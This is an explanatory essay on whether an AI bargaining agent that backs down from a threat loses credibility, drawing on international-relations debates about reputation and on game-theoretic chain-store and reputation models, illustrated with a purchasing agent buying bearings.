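# Whether backing down damages an AI agent's future credibility

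## What is in dispute

An AI agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal, and sometimes bargains for them. Threats and refusals in bargaining only work on someone who believes them. If an agent makes a threat and then backs down, its later threats may therefore be less effective, because others may hear about it and stop taking them seriously. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether states lose credibility in this way, and most of the concepts used here come from that debate.

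Suppose a purchasing agent needs 1,000 bearings for a manufacturer, and a seller asks $100 apiece. The agent threatens to leave the negotiation unless the seller drops the price to $92, but the seller refuses. The only other supplier charges $104, so leaving would cost the manufacturer an extra $4,000, and the agent accepts $100. The next month, the agent is buying again, and the sellers it approaches can read a full log of the negotiation. Should they take its next threat less seriously? And if the agent expected that they would, should it have left and paid $104?

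### The terms

Resolve is how much loss or risk an actor will bear rather than give way on an issue. For states the risk is usually war, so the political scientists Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, define resolve as how far a state will risk war to get what it wants. They trace it to how much an actor values whatever is in dispute and how bad it considers fighting to be. Both can change over time and from one issue to the next, so an agent might hold out for weeks over the price of steel and give in at once over packaging. Others cannot see an actor's resolve directly and have to guess at it.

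An actor's credibility is how likely others think it is to carry out a given threat or promise. It depends on the particular threat, and sometimes it requires no history. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, began by observing that nobody doubted federal troops would defend California, while some Frenchmen doubted that American troops would defend France. The country and its past were the same in both cases. Likewise, if a rival supplier had been advertising bearings at $90, any seller would have believed the purchasing agent's threat to leave, even a seller that had never dealt with the agent before.

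An actor's reputation for resolve is how resolved others expect it to be, based on its past behavior. In a review of the research, *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) advise anyone who uses the word "reputation" to specify the trait, the actor who has it and the observers. Observers can disagree, so one actor may have several reputations for the same trait. A strong reputation doesn't mean that everyone expects a fight every time, because one of its benefits, according to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, is that opponents ask for less to begin with. For example, a seller who thinks the agent is firm might open at a lower price, such as $95, so that neither side has to threaten the other.

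Backing down means giving way in a dispute after taking a stand, without being forced to. In a costly display, an actor instead fights or refuses at a loss now so that others will expect firmness later. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo give the example of President Gerald Ford, whose administration responded aggressively when Cambodia seized the US container ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, to show resolve after Vietnam. For the purchasing agent, the costly display would be to leave and pay $104. That gives up $4,000, which makes sense only if it leads later sellers to lower their asking prices by more than $4,000 in total.

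Breaking a promise is a different failing from backing down. Suppose the agent had agreed to pay within 30 days and then paid after 90. Sellers would learn that they can't rely on its word, but they wouldn't learn that it is a soft bargainer, and some might conclude that it is a tough one. Dafoe and colleagues use the term "signaling reputation" for a record of doing what one said one would do, which they treat as separate from a reputation for resolve. The purchasing agent put both at risk because it announced that it would leave and then stayed. If it had asked for $92 without making a threat and then paid $100, its reputation for keeping its word would be intact. Damage to one reputation can still affect the other. Dafoe and colleagues point out that in many cultures a person who loses honour through cowardice also comes to look less honest. Nobody knows whether sellers would link the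 two traits in the same way when judging software.

An agent may also concede because the facts have changed. Suppose the other supplier was charging $91 when the agent made its threat, and a fire at that supplier's plant overnight pushed the price to $104. The threat was sincere. Even a fairly tough buyer would accept $100 the next morning, and doing so reveals only that the agent wouldn't pay an extra $4,000 just to carry out its threat. But outsiders may not be able to tell why it conceded. Schelling remarked that nations sometimes bluff, and sometimes make threats sincerely and change their minds when the moment comes. A bluff, a change of mind and a fire could all lie behind the same two numbers, $92 and $100, and an agent that lost its nerve would have good reason to claim there had been a fire.

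### Schelling's claim

Schelling argued that American threats were interdependent. The United States had to react in one place because otherwise Soviet leaders would not believe that it would react in another. He thought it would be bad if Europeans or Asians considered the United States cowardly, but far worse if the Soviets did, since deterrence depended on what the Soviets expected.

Schelling illustrated the logic by imagining that the United States let the Soviets have California. After that, he wrote, it could not convince them that Oregon or Florida was out of reach. If it then attacked them in full force when they tried to take Texas, they "could sue for breach of promise", because giving up California had implied that they could have Texas. Deterrence far from home depends on giving places like Berlin some of California's status. Once a place has that status, a government that abandons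 it makes its other commitments less credible, even if it never meant to take on the commitment. Schelling thought the United States had lost some credibility in this way over the Berlin Wall, though it had never clearly committed itself to stopping the Wall from going up.

Officials reasoned that backing down damages credibility well before Schelling wrote it down. President Harry Truman justified intervention in Korea on the grounds that failing to respond "would be an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere". Schelling later wrote that the United States had lost thirty thousand dead in that war to save face, and that it was undoubtedly worth it.

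Vietnam made the argument notorious. The Pentagon official John McNaughton put percentages on American aims in a first draft of a *Plan of Action for South Vietnam* (1965), written that March. He gave 70% to avoiding a humiliating defeat that would damage the American "reputation as a guarantor", 20% to keeping the territory out of Chinese hands, and 10% to the welfare of the South Vietnamese. Two weeks later President Lyndon Johnson (1965), in *Excerpts from Speech Given by President Johnson at Johns Hopkins University*, said that abandoning Vietnam would shake people's confidence in America's word "from Berlin to Thailand". Both texts conflate a guarantor's reputation, which is largely for keeping promises to friends, with what an enemy would expect, which was the main subject of Schelling's argument.

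If the claim is false, much of that sacrifice achieved nothing. This is why the claim drew determined critics, including Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press, who looked for the effect in records of past crises and mostly did not find it.

It matters how strong a claim the critics were attacking. In the strongest version, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo describe it, a state's conduct towards one country in a territorial dispute in Asia changes what a second country expects of it in a quarrel over a regime in Europe. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo believe that reputations for resolve are real and important, but even they say that interdependence on this scale rests more on assumption than on argument. In *Selling Schelling Short*, Mitton (2015) argues that Schelling never held the strong version, and that critics mistook his remarks about one long rivalry for a general law and overlooked his warning that saving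 face is not always worthwhile. This seems fair to Schelling, but it doesn't defend the domino theory, the belief that one loss to communism would lead to others, because that theory depended on the strong version.

Mitton finds the general argument in Schelling's earlier book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A union that bargains with many employers can say, believably, that it can't give in to one because the others would expect the same. An employer with one plant and one union can't make that argument. The advantage goes to whoever can point to other negotiations that a concession would harm. An agent that buys from many sellers is in the union's position, and a log that all of them can read strengthens that position. The log makes backing down more damaging, so a seller who knows that others will see the outcome has some reason to believe the agent would rather leave than concede.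 This doesn't guarantee that the seller will give in, and the seller of bearings did not.

### What a loss of reputation requires

Scholars have lately focused less on whether reputation matters and more on when it does. Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020), in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, see this shift as a step towards consensus. Backing down damages the purchasing agent's credibility only if later sellers learn of it, read it as a sign of the agent's character rather than its situation, and think it relevant to their own dispute with the agent.

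A retreat can damage credibility only with observers who learn of it, and often they don't. Schelling recounts how Rome, having failed to defend its Spanish ally Saguntum against Hannibal, asked another Spanish people, the Volciani, to join it against Carthage. One of their elders advised the Romans to look for allies somewhere that had never heard of Saguntum. (Rome's offence was a broken promise, but news of a retreat travels the same way.) Observers also need to know that there was a stand to retreat from. Dafoe and colleagues note that if nobody thinks the American commitment to Japan covers the disputed Senkaku/Diaoyu islands, failing to defend them does little harm to America's reputation. Similarly, a log that listed only final prices would show that a buyer paid $100, but not that the buyer had backed down.

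States are easy to identify, but a software agent can return under another name. A persistent identity is an identifier, such as a cryptographic key or a registry entry, that could let others recognise the same agent across dealings. An interaction log is a stored record of what the agent offered, threatened, conceded and did. With both, the learning step becomes easy because a seller can look up the agent and read the exact exchange.

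They help much less with the question of character. The purchasing agent's log contains the $92 and the $100, but probably not the other supplier's price of $104, because no sensible buyer tells a seller how bad its alternative is. Yet the interpretation depends on that number. Sellers who knew it would see that most buyers would have done the same, and would learn little about the agent. If theyTHOUGHT the other supplier charged $100.50, they would see an agent unwilling to pay even 50 cents more per bearing to stand firm. Researchers don't fully understand how observers choose between such interpretations, even when the observers are judging states. Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler conclude that the recent literature still can't fully explain how people draw inferences about reputation.

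There is also some doubt about whose character backing down reveals. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether observers blame the leader, the party, the government or the nation when a country backs down. When an AI agent backs down, the cause might be the underlying model, the agent's instructions, or a principal who urgently needed the goods at the time.

According to Dafoe and colleagues, theorists generally agree that past behaviour is a better guide the more alike the two situations are, but nobody has established how quickly its value falls off with differences in region, issue, time or stakes. Some people generalise widely from a single case. President Barack Obama warned the Syrian government in 2012 that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line", and when a sarin attack killed some 1,400 people a year later, advocates of air strikes said that American credibility was at stake well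 beyond Syria. Mitton, who thinks reputation does matter, rejects the idea that credibility in Ukraine depended on what happened in Syria, but allows that some lessons might carry over to Iran, another authoritarian Middle Eastern power in a dispute over weapons of mass destruction. For the purchasing agent, another order of bearings next month would be a close match. In a dispute over a software licence worth a hundred times as much, a seller would have reason to give the agent's past behaviour less weight, but couldn't work out from the log how much less.

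Observers can go through all these steps and still misjudge the actor. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, reasoned that since the Suez crisis of 1956 Britain had negotiated over its colonial troubles instead of using force, most recently in Rhodesia. He knew about the retreats, took them as typical of Britain, and thought they applied to the Falklands too. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo use the episode as evidence that reputations for irresolution do form. But Britain sent a task force and took the islands back.

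## Models in which fighting early pays

Economists have modeled this problem as a firm that faces one challenger after another. The firm might fight the first few at a loss to keep the rest away, and so earn back what it lost. This plan fails completely in the first such model, but a very small change in what the challengers know makes it work.

### Selten's chain store

Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, told a story about a fictitious chain store and its potential competitors. In the version he published in 1978, the company has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one local business that might open a rival shop. The 20 competitors decide in turn, and everybody sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor enters, the chain store can accommodate it, which means sharing the market peacefully, or fight it with a price war that hurts both of them. Rosenthal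 (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, lists the payoffs for a single town:

| What happens | Competitor earns | Chain store earns |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Competitor enters, store accommodates | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, store fights | 0 | 0 |

The store wants the largest total over all 20 towns. If it accommodates every competitor, it earns 40. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, supposes instead that the store fights the first seven competitors and this frightens off the next nine. The store then earns nothing in the first seven towns and 45 in the next nine, which is more than it would earn by accommodating everyone, with four towns still to go.

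Game theorists solve this game by backward induction, which starts from the last town. If competitor 20 enters, the store has no later competitor to deter, so it accommodates and earns 2 rather than fighting and earning 0. Competitor 20 can predict this, so it enters whatever happened in the other 19 towns. In town 19, then, fighting would cost the store 2 without changing what happens in town 20, so the store accommodates there too, and competitor 19 enters. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every competitor enters and the store never fights. This is the only equilibrium in which nobody relies on a threat that would be irrational to carry out.

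Selten found the result implausible. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) reports that he thought competitors who had watched the store fight several times would change their plans. Under the induction, competitor 8 must still be certain that the store won't fight it, even if it has seen seven price wars in a row. Selten saw no mistake in the logic, but he concluded that well-informed people wouldn't follow it and that explaining what they do would take a theory of limited rationality.

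Rosenthal answered that players can never be sure what others will do later, and should attach probabilities to it. He gave the example of another game, in which two players take turns. If the last player has a 10% chance of making the wrong move, the same mistake does less harm one turn earlier. Rosenthal assumed that less harmful mistakes are more common, so the chance of a mistake on that earlier turn rises to 22%. It keeps rising as one works backwards, and reaches 100% before one gets back to the first turn. In the chain-store game, small doubts about the last towns could grow in the same way until most competitors stayed out. The weakness, which Rosenthal acknowledged, is that somebody has to make up the probabilities.

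### A small chance of a tough incumbent

Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) keeps everyone fully rational but changes what the challengers know. It calls the established firm the incumbent or monopolist and the challengers entrants. The entrants think there is a small probability, p, that the incumbent is tough. An ordinary incumbent loses by fighting, as Selten's did. A tough one would rather fight than accommodate, perhaps because its costs are low or its owners enjoy fighting, so it always fights. Whether the incumbent is tough or ordinary is its type, the term in such models for a player's hidden characteristic that others try to infer.

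An entrant earns b if the incumbent accommodates it, b − 1 if the incumbent fights and 0 if it stays out, where b lies between 0 and 1. An ordinary incumbent earns 0 if it accommodates, −1 if it fights and a if nobody enters. Since a is greater than 1, the incumbent gains more from keeping out one entrant than it loses in one fight.

With these payoffs, an entrant expects to earn b minus the probability of a fight, so it stays out when it thinks that probability is above b. In the last market only a tough incumbent would fight, so the entrant stays out if p is above b.

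With two markets left and p below b, an ordinary incumbent would like to fight if this kept the last entrant out. But if it always fought, as a tough incumbent does, the last entrant would learn nothing from a fight and would come in anyway. If it never fought, a fight would prove toughness, and an ordinary incumbent would gain by faking it. In equilibrium, it fights with the probability that makes a fight raise p to exactly b, which leaves the last entrant indifferent between entering and staying out.

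Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then determines how often that is. After a fight, the new p equals the old p divided by the overall probability of a fight. For the new p to equal b, the overall probability of a fight must be p/b. The entrant stays out if p/b is greater than b, which means p is greater than b². By the same argument, entrants stay out when p exceeds b³ with three markets left, and bⁿ with n markets left.

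This threshold falls quickly as n grows. If b is 0.5 and at least ten markets remain, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the incumbent is tough is enough to keep entrants out.

Suppose there are ten markets, b is 0.5, p is 0.1 and a is 2.

| Markets left | Bar (0.5 to the power n) | p | Entrant | Chance that an ordinary incumbent fights if challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 5 | 0.001 to 0.031 | 0.1 | Stays out | 1 |
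| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.1 | Stays out | 7/9 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.1 | Enters | 1/3 |
| 2, after one fight | 0.25 | 0.25 | Undecided | 1/3 |
| 1, after two fights | 0.5 | 0.5 | Undecided | 0 |

The first seven entrants stay out, so the incumbent isn't tested and p remains 0.1. With three markets left, the bar is 0.125, which is above p, so the eighth entrant comes in. A fight now has to raise p to 0.25, so the overall probability of a fight is 0.1/0.25, or 0.4. Tough incumbents account for 0.1 of that. The other 0.3 must come from the 90% of cases in which the incumbent is ordinary, so an ordinary incumbent fights with probability 0.3/0.9, or 1/3. The entrant expects to earn 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which is more than it would earn by staying out.

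If the incumbent accommodates, both remaining entrants come in and it accommodates them too. If it fights, p rises to 0.25, and the next entrant expects to earn nothing whether or not it enters. In equilibrium this entrant stays out with probability 1/a, here one half, because fighting then loses the incumbent 1 for an even chance of earning 2, which leaves it indifferent between fighting and accommodating. If the entrant stays out, p remains at 0.25, below the last entrant's threshold of 0.5, so the last entrant comes in. If the entrant comes in, an ordinary incumbent again fights with probability 1/3, and a second fight raises p to 0.5. The last entrant is then indifferent between entering and staying out. If it enters, an ordinary incumbent accommodates it, because there are no more markets in which a reputation could be useful.

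An ordinary incumbent expects to earn 14 in total, 2 from each of the first seven markets and on average nothing from the last three. It would earn nothing if the entrants knew it was ordinary. The early entrants stay out because it would fight them, so it earns the 14 without fighting. If one entered by mistake with ten markets left, the incumbent would lose 1 by fighting but preserve the 12 it expects from the next six markets, while accommodating would leave it with nothing.

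The purchasing agent's figures fit this game well. A seller that insists on $100 is like an entrant that comes in, and a seller that drops its price to $92 is like one that stays out. Compared with paying $100, leaving costs the agent $4,000 and paying $92 saves it $8,000. In units of $4,000, a is therefore 2. Suppose each bearing costs the seller $84 to make. By insisting on $100, the seller gains $8,000 if the agent pays and loses an $8,000 profit if the agent leaves, so b is 0.5. If the agent has ten orders to place with ten sellers, and each seller thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent always walks away, the first seven sellers charge $92 and the agent saves $56,000. If a seller insisted on $100 anyway when the agent had at least five orders left, including that one, the agent should leave and pay $104.

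### One retreat ends the reputation

In Kreps and Wilson's model, a single accommodation permanently drops p to zero, because a tough incumbent always fights. Everyone then knows that the incumbent is ordinary, so Selten's induction applies to the remaining markets and every later entrant comes in. If the incumbent fights one of them, the others ignore the fight. The agent didn't leave, so by this reasoning every seller that reads its log would charge $100 from now on, and leaving next time would waste $4,000.

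This follows from assuming a tough type who never gives way. A tough incumbent might instead accommodate one time in three, perhaps because it sometimes faces an emergency like the fire at the other supplier's plant. In the example, an ordinary incumbent with three markets left accommodates two times in three. If it kept doing so, an accommodation would lower p from 10% to about 5%. If a tough incumbent accommodated only one time in ten, p would fall to 1.6%. These figures show only the direction of the effect, because in a full solution the ordinary incumbent would change its behaviour too. A seller therefore learns less from seeing the agent accept $100 when tough buyers accept it more often.

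Kreps and Wilson acknowledged that reputation is easy to destroy in their model, and wrote that "the power of reputation seems to be positively related to its fragility." The incumbent fights because it would lose every later market if it retreated once. If it could retreat occasionally and lose little, it would have less reason to fight, and entrants would have less reason to fear it.

The drop to zero is also partly an assumption. Both types would fight in the early markets, so nobody expects an accommodation, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what entrants should conclude from one. Kreps and Wilson had to choose that conclusion. They also found an equilibrium in which entrants take fighting as a sign of weakness. With two markets left, b at 0.5 and a two-thirds chance that the incumbent is tough, the entrant comes in and both types accommodate it. The last entrant therefore learns nothing,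 still sees a two-thirds chance of toughness, and stays out. Neither type fights, because a fight would bring the last entrant in. Kreps and Wilson excluded this equilibrium by requiring that fighting never make an incumbent look less tough. That requirement seems sensible for price wars, but less obviously so for software, since a seller might attribute an abrupt walkout to a malfunction.

### Many kinds of incumbent

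*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), published in the same journal issue, reaches a similar result with a different kind of uncertainty. In its model, the incumbent always loses money by fighting, but entrants aren't sure that it is choosing whether to fight. They allow a small probability that it follows a fixed rule of fighting everyone, and another that it follows a fixed rule of accommodating everyone. If the incumbent does choose, only it knows whether fighting is cheap or expensive.

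Entrants also vary, and some have such poor alternatives that they enter even when certain of a fight. So fights do happen in this model, whereas in the ten-market example the early fights are only threatened.

Milgrom and Roberts show that with many markets left, even an incumbent that finds fighting costly may be willing to fight. As fewer markets remain, only incumbents with lower and lower costs of fighting will do so, so a late fight reveals more than an early one. If the purchasing agent walked away on the second of 50 orders, sellers would learn little, because almost any buyer with 48 orders to come would have done the same. They would learn a lot if it walked away on the 49th. But a single failure to fight ends the reputation, as in Kreps and Wilson's version, and for the same reason.

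Fighting early can deter later entrants even if they begin with only a slight suspicion that the incumbent fights by rule. Milgrom and Roberts calculate the largest number of entrants that could ever challenge an incumbent that fights every time. In their example, even the entrant with the worst alternative earns three quarters as much by staying out as by entering unopposed. If entrants initially put the chance that the incumbent fights by rule at about one in a thousand, at most four ever enter, however many markets there are. The limit rises to nine if they put the chance at one in a million, and to 14 at one in a billion.

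An incumbent can even deter an entrant who knows that the incumbent is ordinary. In another of their examples, an ordinary incumbent faces two entrants. The first knows that the incumbent is ordinary, and the incumbent thinks there is an even chance that the second knows too. A fight costs 0.2, and keeping the second entrant out is worth 1. An uninformed second entrant stays out after seeing a fight, so fighting the first is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average, while accommodating is worth nothing. The incumbent would therefore fight, so the first entrant stays out. A seller that has found out about the $104 might likewise drop its price if it thought the agent wanted to keep other sellers guessing.

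Selten's induction therefore requires common knowledge that the incumbent is ordinary, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Kreps and Wilson considered this a very strong assumption for any real situation, and it is a very strong one for purchasing too.

### What the result needs

Wilson (1987), in *Deterrence in Oligopolistic Competition*, doubted that conclusions about firms apply to states, because their situations are so different. His warning applies less to an AI purchasing agent, since it operates in a market. But the models still depend on conditions that the agent may not meet.

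The agent must have enough future business. Milgrom and Roberts found that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it. An agent that a firm sets up for one purchase has no reason to pay $104. The agent must also place enough value today on later savings. Kreps and Wilson calculated that an ordinary incumbent gives in to the first challenge if it values a payoff in the next period at less than 1/(a + 1) of the same payoff now. In the bearings example that threshold is one third, and a manufacturer that orders every month values next month's payoff at far more than that.

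However, few manufacturers know which order will be their last. Milgrom and Roberts show that when there is no last market, an incumbent that cares enough about the future can deter entrants even if everyone knows it is ordinary. But accommodating every entrant forever is also an equilibrium, as are countless patterns in between. An open-ended future therefore makes it possible for the agent to have a tough reputation, but doesn't guarantee that sellers will respond to it.

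These models assume that players who know when a game will end reason backwards from that point. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 language models on 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In ten-round games of cooperation, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when the other player could no longer punish defection. A seller that expected every agent to behave like an ordinary buyer on its last order would be right about only some language models.

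The history must be public and include the fights, because the models assume that every entrant sees every earlier move. An interaction log can provide this, but a marketplace that recorded only completed sales would show when the agent backed down and not when it carried out a threat. If the agent pays $100 after threatening to leave, the sale appears in the record. If it leaves, the first seller has no sale to report, and the other supplier's record shows only that somebody paid $104. The agent would have spent $4,000 to carry out its threat without later sellers being able to see that it had.

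A run of easy purchases doesn't help the agent's reputation either. In the ten-market example, p is still 0.1 after seven entrants have stayed out, because an incumbent that nobody challenges reveals nothing. Sellers who read that the agent had paid $92 seven times would be no surer that it was tough. The models also assume that sellers learn about the agent only from its conduct. In Dilmé and Kolb's version, where news about the incumbent's type also comes from other sources, the incumbent has less reason to build a reputation.

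The argument requires the incumbent's type to stay the same throughout, and Kreps and Wilson fix it before the first market. But the manufacturer could replace the language model that runs its agent, or rewrite the agent's instructions, between one order and the next. Affonso found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma changed greatly between model generations. It fell from 50.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. These figures measure cooperation, so they don't show that toughness in bargaining changed as much, but they give a seller reason to question whether an old log describes the agent it is dealing with. If sellers start afresh after every upgrade, the agent loses less by retreating than it would in the model, and so gains less by paying $104.

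Each dispute must also resemble the last. The chain store faces the same choice with the same payoffs in every town, but the agent's payoffs change whenever the other supplier changes its price. If that supplier charged $120, leaving would cost the agent $20,000, and it would need three later concessions of $8,000 to make up for the loss. An agent that walked away at $104 might well pay at $120, so a seller who knew about the change should not treat the two cases alike. Milgrom and Roberts cite the economist F. M. Scherer, who thought that fighting might deter entrants if they saw the markets as similar enough, but added that very little was known about how far business managers generalise from past events.

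Generalising from one kind of dealing to another looks even riskier. In Affonso's games, the models that cooperated most in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when they bargained. Demands against other models ranged from 32% to 51% of what was on offer. A seller that read only about the agent's good behaviour in joint projects would have little idea how it bargains.

Finally, the entrants must begin with the same p, and each must know that the others do. This shared prior, as game theorists call it, lets the incumbent work out exactly how each entrant will interpret a fight. Sellers have no shared prior about software. One might think that half of all purchasing agents walk away when refused, and another that none do. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, an entrant that starts with p at zero never revises it, so the second seller would learn nothing from watching the agent leave. If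 that seller instead thought there was one chance in a thousand that the agent was the kind that walks away, and ten orders remained, it would lower its price immediately.

On the other hand, a tough type is easier to believe in when the buyer is a program. Milgrom and Roberts suggested that an incumbent might have committed in advance to fighting, or might not be calculating its best response at all. That is harder to imagine of a chain store than of a purchasing agent whose instructions forbid it to pay more than $92. A seller can't easily tell such an agent from one that is free to give in.

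The sellers, who so far have only had to decide whether to insist, may have reputations of their own to protect. Kreps and Wilson also considered a single entrant that meets the incumbent repeatedly and might itself be tough, meaning that it enters even when it expects a fight. Each side then has a reason to hold out, and two ordinary players may both lose money until one of them gives up. In a continuous-time version with the figures used here, an ordinary agent that the seller thinks has a 10% chance of being tough expects to gain nothing if the seller's own chance of being tough is above about 32%. If the seller's chance is 20%, the agent expects only about 37% of what it would have earned from a seller that was certainly ordinary. A manufacturer that buys from the same seller every month is closer to this situation than to Selten's 20 towns.

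Even if all these conditions held, the conclusion would depend on what the sellers initially suspected about the purchasing agent. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could make such a model produce any result by choosing the small uncertainty cleverly. Wilson describes a case in which a different uncertainty leads to the opposite behaviour. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, and there is a small chance that one of them is an automaton that cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move. Both players cooperate until nearly the end, because an ordinary player gains by imitating the automaton. Similarly, if sellers suspected that a purchasing agent might be programmed to return favours, the agent would have reason to build a reputation for that instead. Game theory can't determine which suspicion the sellers hold, as Kreps and Wilson acknowledged,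 so someone would have to find out from the sellers.

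## Models in which the record counts for less

In Kreps and Wilson's model, backing down once ruins an incumbent's reputation for toughness because a tough incumbent never backs down. If tough agents also back down sometimes, the damage depends on how often tough and soft agents would each do so in the same situation.

### What one concession reveals

Suppose a seller thinks the purchasing agent is equally likely to be firm or soft. In an ordinary negotiation, a firm agent concedes 10% of the time and a soft one 60%. The probability that the agent is firm and concedes is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the total probability of a concession is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. By Bayes' rule, if the agent concedes, the seller's belief that it is firm falls from 0.5 to 0.05 / 0.35, or about 0.14.

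Now suppose the agent's only alternative was so expensive that 90% of firm buyers and 95% of soft ones would have conceded. The same calculation puts the probability that the agent is firm at 0.45/0.925, or about 0.49, so the seller has learned almost nothing. It would take about 33 such concessions to hurt the agent's reputation as much as one concession in an ordinary negotiation.

A refusal, by contrast, makes the agent look no firmer when the alternative is expensive, because few firm agents would pay that much to leave either. With these figures, walking away from an ordinary negotiation raises the seller's belief that the agent is firm to 0.69, and walking away despite the expensive alternative raises it to 0.67. The expensive walkout would be more convincing only if soft agents almost never made one.

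A seller who can't tell which situation the agent was in has to average over them. If the seller thinks they are equally likely, its belief falls to 0.39 in either case. That is too low for an agent that had a good reason to concede and too high for one that didn't.

A log could separate the two cases only if it included the price of the agent's best alternative when it conceded, how soon the manufacturer needed the parts, and any limits in the agent's instructions. The manufacturer could release these details after the negotiation, preferably with confirmation from the other supplier. Sellers would also need to compare many agents' logs to learn how often firm agents concede under such pressure.

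### Records without the circumstances

Luo and Wolitzky (2025), in *Marginal Reputation*, study situations where others see what an actor did but not what it knew at the time. In their main example, a defender faces a series of potential attackers, each of whom decides whether to attack. The defender receives a private, usually accurate signal of whether an attack occurred, then decides whether to fight. Later attackers see how often the defender has fought, but not its signals.

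An agent that has fought half the time may be fighting whenever it detects an attack, which gives attackers reason to hold back. It may also be fighting at random, in which case attackers have no reason to hold back, because they run the same risk if they behave. Luo and Wolitzky quote Schelling's similar point that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step deters only if that person also expects not to be shot for stopping.

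Luo and Wolitzky find that whether a record of frequent fighting deters attackers depends on when the defender loses least by fighting. If it loses less by fighting after an attack than at other times, attackers can infer that a defender who wants such a record will fight after attacks, so the record deters them. If it loses less when nobody has attacked, they can infer that it will do its fighting then, and the record does not deter them.

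For example, suppose the signal is right 90% of the time, and the defender earns 1 in a peaceful round, 0.3 if it lets an attack pass and 0 if it fights one. Suppose also that it earns 0.4 if it fights when nobody has attacked. It then loses 0.6 by fighting when nobody has attacked, more than the 0.3 it loses by fighting an attacker. By Luo and Wolitzky's formulas, a patient defender in this case earns at least about 0.9 per round. If it instead earns 0.8 by fighting when nobody has attacked, it loses only 0.2 by doing so. A patient defender then earns only about 0.37 per round, provided that attackers initially see little chance that it is committed to fighting only attackers.

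A log that showed only how often the purchasing agent walked away would create a similar problem. An agent that wanted to walk away from a third of its negotiations would choose the ones where the other supplier was cheap. Sellers who realised this would expect a walkout only when the other supplier was cheap, and they would have expected one then even without the log.

Even a long and accurate record may fail to convince observers. *Reputations in Repeated Games*, a survey by Mailath and Samuelson (2013), explains the usual argument for reputation, which is that observers can't be surprised forever. If they expect an actor to back down and it keeps standing firm, each surprise raises their estimate that it is committed to being firm, until they act on that estimate. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) shows that this argument can fail if observers are even slightly wrong about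 what a committed actor's record would look like.

Vong's example is a firm that can provide high or low quality to a series of customers, who see only whether each result was good or bad. Suppose high quality gives a good result 80% of the time and low quality 50%. If customers know that the firm is an ordinary one, it can earn at most 1.33 per period. If they think there is a small chance that it is committed to always providing high quality, a patient enough firm can earn almost 2. But suppose they believe that a committed firm would get good results 81% of the time. No firm can do better than 80% in the long run, so a long record always fits an ordinary firm slightly better, and the most a patient firm can earn falls back to 1.33.

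The same could happen to a purchasing agent. If firm agents walk away 90% of the time but sellers think the figure is 95%, sellers might attribute a long record of 90% to cheap alternatives. Vong also shows that reputation survives if observers allow for some kind of committed actor whose record would match what they see, even if they are wrong about the details. Deb and Ishii (2025), in *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring*, construct other examples in which reputation fails because observers are unsure how their signals relate to what the actor did.

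### When others can learn the type without a fight

Sellers might also learn about an agent from something other than its past negotiations. Dilmé and Kolb add this possibility to the chain-store game. At the end of each round, everyone sees news about the incumbent, which tends to differ between tough and ordinary incumbents. The incumbent's reputation (the current probability that it is tough) therefore changes even when nobody challenges the incumbent.

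Each round has two reputation cutoffs. An entrant comes in if the incumbent's reputation is below the entry cutoff and stays out if it is above. An ordinary incumbent always fights a challenge if its reputation is above the fighting cutoff. Below that, it fights just often enough that a fight raises its reputation to the fighting cutoff. If an entrant gains as much when the incumbent accommodates it as it loses in a fight, the entry cutoff is half the fighting cutoff. Both cutoffs start low and rise as the last round approaches, because a reputation is worth less when fewer rounds remain.

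Suppose an ordinary incumbent has just fought, raising its reputation to the fighting cutoff. News about the incumbent tends to show that it is ordinary, so its reputation drifts down until it passes the entry cutoff and another entrant comes in. The incumbent must then choose again between giving way and paying for another fight, and it is equally well off either way. The earlier fight gained it only the peaceful rounds in between.

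This limits how much an incumbent should spend on a fight. A more patient incumbent puts more value on the peaceful rounds that follow a fight, but its patience doesn't make them last longer. Full deterrence means that in a long enough game, even a tiny suspicion that the incumbent is tough keeps early entrants out. Dilmé and Kolb prove that above a certain cost of fighting, full deterrence fails however patient the incumbent is.

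In one of their examples, the incumbent gains 1 from each peaceful round and loses 5 from each fight. The news is a number that averages 1 for a tough incumbent and 0 for an ordinary one, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Their formulas imply that when entrants only slightly suspect the incumbent is tough, a fight brings on average no more than 4.9 peaceful rounds, which is less than the incumbent loses by fighting. An entrant that thinks a tough incumbent is unlikely enough enters at the start, however long the game is. As the game gets longer, an ordinary incumbent faces a challenge in almost every round. If the standard deviation were 3, a fight would bring more than 11 peaceful rounds on average, and a patient incumbent could again deter every entrant.

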